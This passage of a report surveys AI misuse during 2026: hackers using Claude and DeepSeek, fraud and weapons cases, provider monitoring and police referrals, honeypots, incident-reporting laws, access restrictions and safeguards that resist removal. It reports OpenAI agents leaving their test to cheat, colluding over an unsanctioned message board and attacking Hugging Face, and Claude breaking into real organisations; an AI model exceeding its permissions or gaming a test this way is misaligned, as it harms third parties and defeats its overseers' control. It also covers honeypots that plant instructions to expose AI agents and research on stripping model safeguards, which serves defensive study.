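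Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a fourth case. A Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, whose first choice of model was unavailable, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to look for targets and attack them without supervision. All the attacks that DeepSeek ran on its own failed. The hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

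The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) states that the hacker chose DeepSeek because Western providers' safeguards had blocked similar misuse. The evidence for this is weaker than the OECD's wording suggests, and Unit 42 calls the explanation likely rather than certain. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that it had refused requests and disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign, but the hacker had barely used Claude, and only for connection tests. If the explanation is right, the refusals did not stop the hacker, though they may have led them to use a less effective tool.

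That advantage may not have lasted. The recovered DeepSeek session dates from May 2026. In October, according to IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026), another Chinese-speaking hacker's AI agents breached more than 100 company websites for $50.

Anthropic described a wider range of attackers in September. All of them used Claude.

| Who, according to Anthropic | Targets | Reported result |
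|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Theft of emails, drone technology and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Companies and their customers | In one case, access tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Several breaches, and over a dozen possible new software flaws in one month |
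| A French-speaking political activist | European parties, media and think tanks | Theft of about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

Anthropic concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an attack. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that investigators had treated it as a mark of state hackers for decades. An investigator who saw only the new software flaws would probably not have guessed that undergraduates were involved. (They may not have been independent, however. The group also ran a system that collected material matching state intelligence priorities, and one of the students was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.)

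The table can't show which kind of attacker is most common, because Anthropic picked its most notable and novel cases.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it with tens of thousands of automated actions. When Fortune (2026) reported the attack, nobody had publicly named its source. The attackers turned out to be the OpenAI agents that had left their test to cheat on it.

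METR investigated the incident in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to join mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. No human had chosen the target or wanted the break-in.

In this case, the spread of capable models helped the victim. Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model to detect the attack and work out its extent, because the safeguards on American models interfered with this work.

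Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three real organisations, treating them as part of the security exercises it was working on. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner. Claude targeted one company because its name happened to match the fictional name in the test. Capacity reports that Anthropic called the incidents an "operational failure".

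Claude was acting on false information about what it was allowed to attack, much as Robert Morris misjudged what his worm would do, while OpenAI's agents left the test to get something from outside it. Correct instructions might have prevented the first kind of accident, but not necessarily the second.

In both cases the agents were running inside a developer's own tests, where safeguards against malicious customers are irrelevant. As with theft, the danger starts before the public has access to the model.

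Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) charts incidents of this kind by AI company, agent and technique. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### Fraud, violence and biology

Outside hacking, most recorded misuse is fraud, which is unsurprising because so many people could attempt it. Of the 426 incidents that MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes to malicious actors, 329 (77%) fall under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In one of the best-known cases, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. In August 2025, Anthropic described a chatbot for romance scams and a service for creating false identities.

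A few violent attackers have also used chatbots. In January 2025 a US soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives beforehand. Both men could probably have found similar information elsewhere, so it is unclear whether AI made either attack more likely or more harmful.

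Organised weapons projects have made more extensive use of AI. Anthropic reports six cases from the past year, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic has no evidence that it fielded a working weapon. In one Russian case, a small, probably freelance team wrote software for a swarm of attack drones. The people who built weapons software already had relevant expertise and hardware, which fits the expectation that when a project needs physical equipment, AI mainly helps those who have it.

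In biology, the published cases concern research that could contribute to a weapon. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that they were examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI.

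Some coverage claimed more than this evidence supports. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that scientific researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Asking for help with a dangerous grant proposal is worrying, but it is far from developing a weapon, and legitimate scientists also study how viruses become more harmful.

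As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of AI materially helping someone to cause mass casualties. This is good news but weak evidence about the risk. Righetti estimated the chance of an engineered epidemic at 1% a year in his main AI scenario, compared with a baseline of 0.15%. Three years without one would be 97% likely at the higher rate and 99.6% likely at the lower, so we can infer almost nothing from their absence about which rate is correct.

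### Attackers who stay out of the record

Both the amateur with 14 victims and the hacker who used DeepSeek became known through their own mistakes. The amateur left his agents on a stranger's server, and the owner found them. The DeepSeek hacker's agent exposed its whole workspace to the internet. More careful people with the same tools could have done the same without appearing in any dataset, so published cases probably make individual attackers look clumsier than they are.

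The record also over-represents models whose developers look for misuse and publish what they find. Anthropic can report only on people who used Claude. Four fifths of the accounts in its study misused Claude Code, but that is weak evidence of which tools attackers in general prefer. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, 170 of the 289 entries name no model. Misuse of open-weight models on private machines could grow considerably before it appeared in the published figures.

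Many of the publishers also have something to sell. Unit 42 follows its account of the failed DeepSeek attacks with a list of Palo Alto Networks products, and writes that the attacks failed by a narrow margin. Anthropic's reports make its models look powerful and the company look vigilant, and it was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the September cases. These interests are a reason to trust specific facts, such as the number of victims, more than broad statements about a new era of attacks. They don't make the cases false, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted to incidents that embarrassed them.

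General incident databases also have weaknesses. MIT uses a language model to classify reports that people submit voluntarily, and warns that their quality varies. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so its claim that hackers have more than doubled their attacks is a lead to follow up rather than a measurement.

Even with these gaps, the record can show that a particular kind of actor has misused AI, but it is much less reliable for judging how often each kind does so or which did so first. States in particular have the skill and the motive to stay hidden.

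### Surprises and successful forecasts

Most of the human attackers fit earlier forecasts. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted attackers like the amateur in Addis Ababa. The security company Malwarebytes predicted more specifically that in 2026, fully autonomous ransomware would let individuals and small crews attack many targets at once (quoted in TechCentral.ie, 2026). Individuals did use AI agents to attack many targets that year, but the best-documented cases involved data theft rather than ransomware, and people still chose most of the targets.

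Forecasts of which actors would benefit first have done worse. *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*, from the British think tank BISI, predicted that criminals would gain most in the short term, while legal and regulatory barriers slowed states down. Criminals have gained, but such barriers don't appear to have slowed the suspected Chinese and Russian groups. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes nearly the opposite sequence, in which AI-run attacks began as state-sponsored experiments and then spread to criminals. The extortion case from August 2025 doesn't fit that sequence either. The safest conclusion is that states and criminals both adopted AI agents within about a year, and that public evidence doesn't show which did so first.

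According to Anthropic, the lone activist used Claude in the spring of 2026 to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and it worked against at least four websites. Finding and exploiting new flaws had been a speciality of states and expert criminals, so it is mildly surprising that one of the earliest public cases of doing this with AI involves an individual with a political cause. Others may well have done it earlier in secret.

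The break-in at Hugging Face was the biggest surprise, at least for people who expected misuse to come from malicious users. Researchers who study AI's own behaviour had warned for years that models might cheat on tests or escape their restrictions, so there is some support for California's claim that the attack was foreseeable. But forecasts about spies, criminals and terrorists came from a different field. A list of likely attackers based only on those forecasts would have included nearly every person in the record but not the 700 AI agents.

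## What can be monitored, and what cannot

People entered that record because somebody could see part of what they did. Anthropic could read what its customers typed, a stranger found the amateur's agents on a server, and Hugging Face noticed the flood of actions on its own systems. If a model runs on a private computer, nobody can detect it in any of these ways until it attacks somebody.

### Accounts on closed services

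The developer of a closed model can monitor the most, because every request and answer passes through its machines. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for people who plan violence. Automated systems scan what users write and do. They include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. A trained reviewer reads whatever the systems flag and the surrounding conversation. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further, rating the risk against set criteria, and notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

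Anthropic similarly combines automated safeguards with investigators. The riskiest hackers that Guru and colleagues studied often looked ordinary, so the company is developing detectors for how a user directs the model, such as in long chains of steps that run without a human.

A provider can't see what someone does with an answer after copying it, or what the same person asks a rival's model. Stolen API keys and resellers hide who is using the model. AISI notes that people who run published weights on their own machines can't be monitored.

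### A million false alarms

Suppose a service has a billion users, 100 of whom intend serious harm. Its detector flags 90% of the dangerous users and only 0.1% of the others, which would be very accurate for a judgement about intent. It flags 90 dangerous users and about a million harmless ones, so roughly one flagged user in 11,000 is dangerous.

The calculation is easiest with odds. If s is the share of dangerous users that the detector flags and f is the share of harmless users it flags, then

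odds after a flag = odds before × s / f

Here the odds before a flag are 1 to 10 million. A flag multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.001, or 900, which gives 1 to about 11,000.

A detector that caught all 100 dangerous users would find only ten more than the original detector, and would still raise almost as many false alarms for each dangerous user caught. Reducing the false-positive rate, f, helps much more, but half of the flagged users would be dangerous only if the detector wrongly flagged just one harmless user in 11 million. The result also depends on the number of dangerous users, which nobody knows. If there were 10,000 instead of 100, about one in 112 users flagged by the original detector would be dangerous.

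### Better odds

A provider can combine several signals and have people review only the cases that remain. This table adds three more checks to the example, again with illustrative error rates.

| Check | Dangerous users who stay under suspicion | Harmless users who stay under suspicion | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| First automated flag | 90 | 1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| Automated check of the account's history (keeps 90% of dangerous users, 1% of harmless ones) | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
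| Human reviewer (90%, 2%) | 73 | 200 | 27% |
| Full investigation (90%, 10%) | 66 | 20 | 77% |

If a review takes ten minutes, one person could review the 10,000 remaining accounts in about a year. Reviewing all million in the same time would take more than 90 people. But every check also misses some dangerous users, and by the end a third of them have got through.

The table optimistically assumes that the checks make independent mistakes. A novelist writing about a bomber may trigger the first flag with one chapter, then fail the history check because the account is full of similar chapters. If the history check cleared only half of the harmless users, 500,000 would remain, and about one in 6,200 suspects would be dangerous.

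Many real signals are also weak. Guru and colleagues report that the techniques most typical of the highest-risk accounts were three to five times as common among them as in the whole group. A signal of that strength can help an investigator rank a few hundred suspects, but it is little use when the odds are 1 to 10 million. Common techniques such as phishing don't help, because they were about equally frequent among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts.

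Looking for dangerous requests is often better than looking for dangerous people, because a provider can't observe intent but can see that somebody wants help making a virus spread more easily. If 100,000 users ask about this kind of work and ten of them mean harm, the original detector would flag nine of those ten along with 100 harmless users. About one in 12 flagged users would be dangerous.

Developers can also respond to a suspicious request more mildly, by refusing it. A wrongful refusal might delay a scientist by an afternoon, whereas a wrongful report to the police could do much more harm. Anthropic now blocks some requests as they arrive, such as requests to develop ransomware. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, it has a programme for verified security professionals. Safeguards can still hinder defenders, as they did when Hugging Face was responding to the attack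 on it. They also miss harm that requires no unusual request, since a fraudulent email can look just like an honest one and a person planning a shooting may need no technical help.

Screening works best when there is a known item to match. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. Matching a file to a known illegal image is far easier than deciding whether an angry conversation reveals a plan to cause harm.

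### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers concluded that it broke the rules, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral to the police then required. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities.

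The early stages of screening therefore worked, picking out one dangerous person among hundreds of millions of users. The failure came at the last decision. A rule that requires imminence will miss people who plan slowly, because an attack eight months away is not imminent in any normal sense. The ban also left OpenAI unable to monitor the user. She had a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

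Whether the rule was the real problem is disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on lawsuits, filed around the start of September, which claim that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the claim is true, better criteria alone would not have helped.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company can treat a threat as imminent. The company had begun to revise its criteria with outside experts several months before the letter. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive its automated systems should be.

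Families of the victims sued OpenAI in April, alleging negligence. They say in their suit that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, 2026). British Columbia sued in September (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Its attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

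A federal proposal, Bill C-34, was already before Parliament. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), it would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols covering self-harm, suicide and violence. One advocate interviewed for the article said the bill's effect would depend on how the details were worked out. The most important detail for a case like this is when a company must call the police.

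OpenAI now refers cases to law enforcement fairly often, with over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals is at most about one per million users in three months. Nobody outside the company can tell how many concerned a real danger. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

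Judging the rule requires more than this one missed warning, which looks obvious in hindsight. One would also need to know how many other people OpenAI banned for violent conversations that June, and how many of them hurt anyone. If OpenAI banned thousands and nearly all were harmless, reporting every one would have sent the police to thousands of innocent people. If it banned a few dozen, the case for reporting them all would be strong.

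Therapists have faced a similar problem for decades. In the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious threat to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company with the same duty would make many more mistakes, because it has hundreds of millions of users and knows far less about each of them than a therapist knows about a few dozen patients.

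### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about anger, fear and violent thoughts, often because they want help or are writing fiction. If they expect a stranger to read their words and perhaps call the police, some will stop asking for help, including a few who need it badly. OpenAI replies that its reviewers have limited access, work in secure systems and are bound by confidentiality. This answers part of the objection, but automated systems still scan everyone's conversations, and users have to take the company's word for how it treats them.

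Mistakes are the more serious worry. Rijo describes the arrest of a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans with ChatGPT to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If he was about to kill his son, the referral was plainly worth making. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Handing over the whole conversation would be fairer to a suspect but would also expose more of what people tell a chatbot in private.

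Governments can also ask for a company's records. The next table compares the requests OpenAI received in two consecutive six-month periods, using figures from *Trust & transparency* and an earlier OpenAI report.

| Type of request | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content, such as account details | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

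OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of the 75 content cases from 2025 but in only one of the ten emergencies. The numbers are small for a service of this size, and part of the growth may come from having more users. Critics of monitoring worry more about what a less scrupulous government could do with the same records. A company could reduce this danger by deleting harmless conversations quickly, but it would then have less history to check when somebody reports a concern.

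The law treats a company reading messages on its own service differently from police reading them. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights involved. A law that authorises a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. The distinction between company and police searches becomes harder to maintain once a law requires companies to search on the state's behalf. American law takes a middle course on child abuse images by requiring providers to report what they find but not to search for it.

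Providers catch attackers who are careless, in a hurry or dependent on the best models, and many attackers are at least one of these. A suspected state group used Claude for espionage, though it could presumably have run its own model. More careful attackers may move to private models, leaving providers to watch mostly harmless people. This concern gets stronger as open-weight models improve.

The objections are strongest against screening everyone's conversations for signs of bad character. They are much weaker against blocking a short list of requests that few people have a good reason to make, such as help with enhancing a pathogen, where a mistake usually leads to a refusal or an appeal.

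### Open-weight models on rented machines

Running a large open-weight model is less private than it sounds, because most people have to rent the machines to do it. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 would fill the memory of twelve high-end gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

How much a hosting company can monitor depends on the service it sells. A company that runs the model and charges for each request receives the text of those requests, so it could screen them much as OpenAI does. A company that rents out bare machines normally sees a customer's name, payment and hours of use, but not the prompts. The police could still use those records to find a suspect after an attack.

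Companies that host other developers' models have less reason than those developers to monitor use closely. They compete on price, many promise not to store what customers write, and any harm would involve a model they didn't build. Customers can also switch hosts, so monitoring is likely to work best against people who don't expect it, or for a few kinds of requests that every large host agrees to block.

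Hosts will lose even this partial view as models that fit on a home computer catch up. If those models keep catching up within about a year, a government that wants hosts to keep records or block certain requests should expect hosts to see the use of each new capability for about that long, and for less time if compression improves.

### Large purchases of computing power

Training a frontier model is much harder to hide than using one. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so a run of that size would occupy roughly 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers would notice demand on that scale. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required American developers to report runs above this threshold to the government,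 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

An attacker could run GLM-5.2 on eight chips, too few to attract anyone's attention. Monitoring computing power can therefore show who is able to build the next frontier model, but not who is using the previous one. It also misses ways of adding a capability that need less computing power, such as the further training that gave GLM-5.3 its hacking ability. To anyone counting chips, that training would have looked like routine development.

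As training gets more efficient, a fixed threshold also misses more of the models that matter. If it were lowered to compensate, it would cover more and more small developers.

### Tests of newly released weights

Government testers can download a new open-weight model and find out what it can do, but usually not before the public can, unless the developer cooperates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17, so anyone could use the model for a month before the American government's findings were public.

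These tests give defenders warning of likely attacks, and they cover models that no provider is monitoring. They don't show who has downloaded the weights or why. They can also underestimate a model's ability. AISI writes that it probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models in its July tests because it did not tune its set-up for each one. An attacker who worked on a single model for several months might get better results.

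### Decoys

A honeypot is a decoy system that looks vulnerable and exists only to record attacks. Legitimate users have no reason to connect to it, so almost everything it records is suspicious. Symantec's honeypot, which posed as an unprotected AI service, received the full instructions one group had given its agent.

Other decoys try to distinguish AI agents from ordinary attack programs. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran one in late 2024 and early 2025. It hid instructions in the text the decoy showed to intruders. A simple program ignores such text and a human would find it odd, but a language model may obey it. The researchers also measured reaction times, because a model usually answers within seconds and a person takes longer. In about three months they recorded more than 8 million attempts to break in, eight of which looked as if they might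 come from AI agents. That number is now badly out of date because AI ran so many attacks in 2026, but the method still works on agents that can be tricked into revealing themselves.

Unlike account monitoring, decoys can detect an AI-driven attack wherever the model runs. Even an open-weight model on a private machine has to contact its target, and that target can be a decoy. But decoys mostly catch attackers who search the internet for anything vulnerable. Someone who wants to break into one particular ministry may never touch a decoy. Decoys also can't reveal much about an attacker who prepares everything with AI and then types the commands by hand.

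### Incident reports and the laws that require them

Even if nobody notices an attack in progress, reporting it afterwards can still help the next target. But voluntary reporting leaves large gaps. Most of the attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* were each reported by only one independent publisher, and would be missing from the record if that publisher had not reported them.

Two American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report some safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large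 developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- access to a model's weights without permission, or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
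- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Stealing a model's weights is one way a capability spreads, but if the thief kept quiet, the theft would not trigger the duty to report, because nobody would yet have been hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody either, so it would have to be reported only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception. The law does not cover OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge account, because it deals with catastrophes and sets no rule for when to warn the police about a customer.

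The laws place duties on developers, so a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model has no duties under them unless it also trains frontier models. A bank that suffers an AI-run attack may have to report it under other rules, but often can't tell which model the attacker used.

Developers also warn each other. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic shares technical traces of attacks, descriptions of attackers' methods and the results of its investigations with partners in government and industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This matters because someone banned by one provider can open an account with another the same day. But the main Chinese open-weight developers are not members,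 and many banned users would turn to their models. Sharing also makes a mistaken ban more harmful, since the customer could lose access to several services at once.

### Physical supplies

Anyone planning a biological attack has to obtain materials, which leaves traces that no language model can remove. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is more like matching known illegal images than guessing at intent, and few customers have reason to order the genes of a dangerous virus. It works equally well whether the customer took advice from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

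However, the supplier sees only its own orders, not what the same customer buys elsewhere. It may not recognise a new sequence as dangerous if it resembles nothing on the list. Some suppliers don't screen at all, and a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine may not need a supplier. Hacking has no comparable checkpoint because it requires only a computer and an internet connection.

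## Restricting access, and how long it works

Hackers don't depend on a supplier who could refuse an order, so keeping an exploit-writing model from attackers requires restricting either the model itself or what a developer needs to build one. Companies and governments have tried several such restrictions, but most work only until another developer publishes a model that can do the same thing.

### Choosing the users

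On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing, giving the model to a small group of organisations whose software many others depend on, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. According to Fasano and colleagues, these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic kept the arrangement for the later Mythos 5, which Baptista and Chen describe as Claude Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed.

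OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic restricts its model to a small group, while OpenAI wants to reach many more defenders and gives them different levels of access (Ee and Kraprayoon, *Beyond Glasswing*, 2026). In June OpenAI made its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable. It outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026).

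A larger programme protects more software but is harder to keep closed. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 39% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500. A large programme can still make sense if the developer notices intruders quickly and shuts them out.

Managed access prevents people from getting a model by simply opening an account, but it covers only one company's model. Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in June that open-weight models had tended to trail the frontier by about eight months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, 143 days after Glasswing began. Defenders with the newest restricted models still had an advantage then, since by Z.ai's own figures GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

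The head start also helps less than the number of discovered flaws suggests. Ee and Kraprayoon think AI has so far made finding vulnerabilities much easier than repairing them, because developers must test each repair and customers must install it. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, as in Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (April 2026) expected attackers to exploit more known flaws that many users have not yet fixed.

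Managed access can also delay useful products, and it divides organisations into those with the best defensive tools and those without. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American companies. A hospital or water utility benefits when those companies fix the software it buys, but it can't use the model to check its own systems.

### Guarding the weights and the answers

Managed access also fails if someone steals the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security. These range from a level that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states.

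One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was doing this. Copying a 750-gigabyte model over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 100 minutes. At one megabyte per second it takes almost nine days, which gives the company much longer to notice. A thief who first compressed the model would need less time. Anthropic's security standard at that point did not aim to stop states that specifically targeted the company.

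This kind of security costs money and slows down the researchers who work with the weights. A company can guard its weights for as long as it likes, but security can only stop theft, and the weights are worth much less to an attacker once somebody else publishes a comparable model.

Developers also try to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. They check customers' identities, ban suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning. Ee and Kraprayoon call this practice, hostile distillation, "profoundly difficult to stop". Consistent with this, proxy services quickly replaced the accounts that Anthropic banned. The measures also burden honest customers, who have to prove who they are and can't read the reasoning behind the answers they pay for.

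How much these limits reduce misuse depends on how capable the copies are. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 stated that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this was true until recently but no longer always is, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. If the memorandum is right, distilled models are worse at hacking than they look, and blocking distillation mostly protects American companies' revenue. Blocking distillation matters more for security if Lebovic is right.

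Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a model's capability comes from distillation. Researchers at Graphistry, who tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity investigations, suggested it might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai, the model's developer, did not answer a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Fewer chips

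Export controls on chips are meant to slow independent development. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it also put Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, on a list of companies that American firms need a licence to supply. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 nineteen months later.

The controls could still have delayed it. If they multiply a developer's computing costs by k, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the developer has to wait an extra log k / log r years to afford it. The table uses the two rates from the earlier cost estimates.

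| Effect of the controls on computing costs | Extra wait if costs fall 15-fold a year | Extra wait if costs fall 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Five times as high | 7 months | 15 months |
| Ten times as high | 10 months | 22 months |

These figures assume that a developer can get enough chips by paying more. A strict limit on the number of chips would have a larger effect, especially on the largest training runs. Pukar Hamal, the chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. Smuggling weakens any limit on chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

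Chip controls do almost nothing to stop people from using a model that already exists. The German site KIberblick notes in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai's model also runs on Ascend chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. The controls cost American chip makers sales and give Chinese developers a reason to write software for Huawei's chips instead.

### Building the limit into the model

All of the restrictions above stop working once a developer publishes a capable model's weights. Researchers have therefore looked for limits that stay with the model. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, or train the model so that its safeguards are hard to remove.

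*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on filtering. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data with text about biological threats filtered out. The filtered models performed much worse on that subject but no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training these models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models protected by earlier methods applied after training.

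That is a strong result, but even the longest of these attacks was cheap in computing terms. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the attack needed

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

which is roughly nine hours of work for one Nvidia H100 chip. The bigger obstacle is finding hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text, which is easier for a state laboratory than for a novice. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when somebody put it in front of them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore removes what a model remembers but not its ability to understand a document.

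Filtering should work less well for hacking than for pathogens, because knowledge about a particular pathogen is a small and fairly separate part of what a model learns, while exploit writing draws on ordinary programming. Mythos Preview learned to write exploits without specific training. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding flaws, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. Moonshot removed hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model still matched the best closed models of June at attacking test networks. Removing the ability completely would probably mean making the model a worse programmer, which few customers would accept.

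Safeguards designed to resist removal have a weaker record. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model against simulated attempts to strip its safeguards, and reported that the safeguards withstood thousands of steps of further training. Qi and colleagues then tested this method and another one, and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat them. A defence of this kind fails if an attacker finds even one way of training the model that removes the safeguards.

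Developers can train a model to suppress a skill, but the skill usually survives underneath and returns after a little more training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes training a new model on the outputs of the first. The new model copied the visible behaviour without most of the hidden skill, which made the skill much harder to restore. Lee and colleagues tested the method on small models, and it requires much of the computing needed for a full training run.

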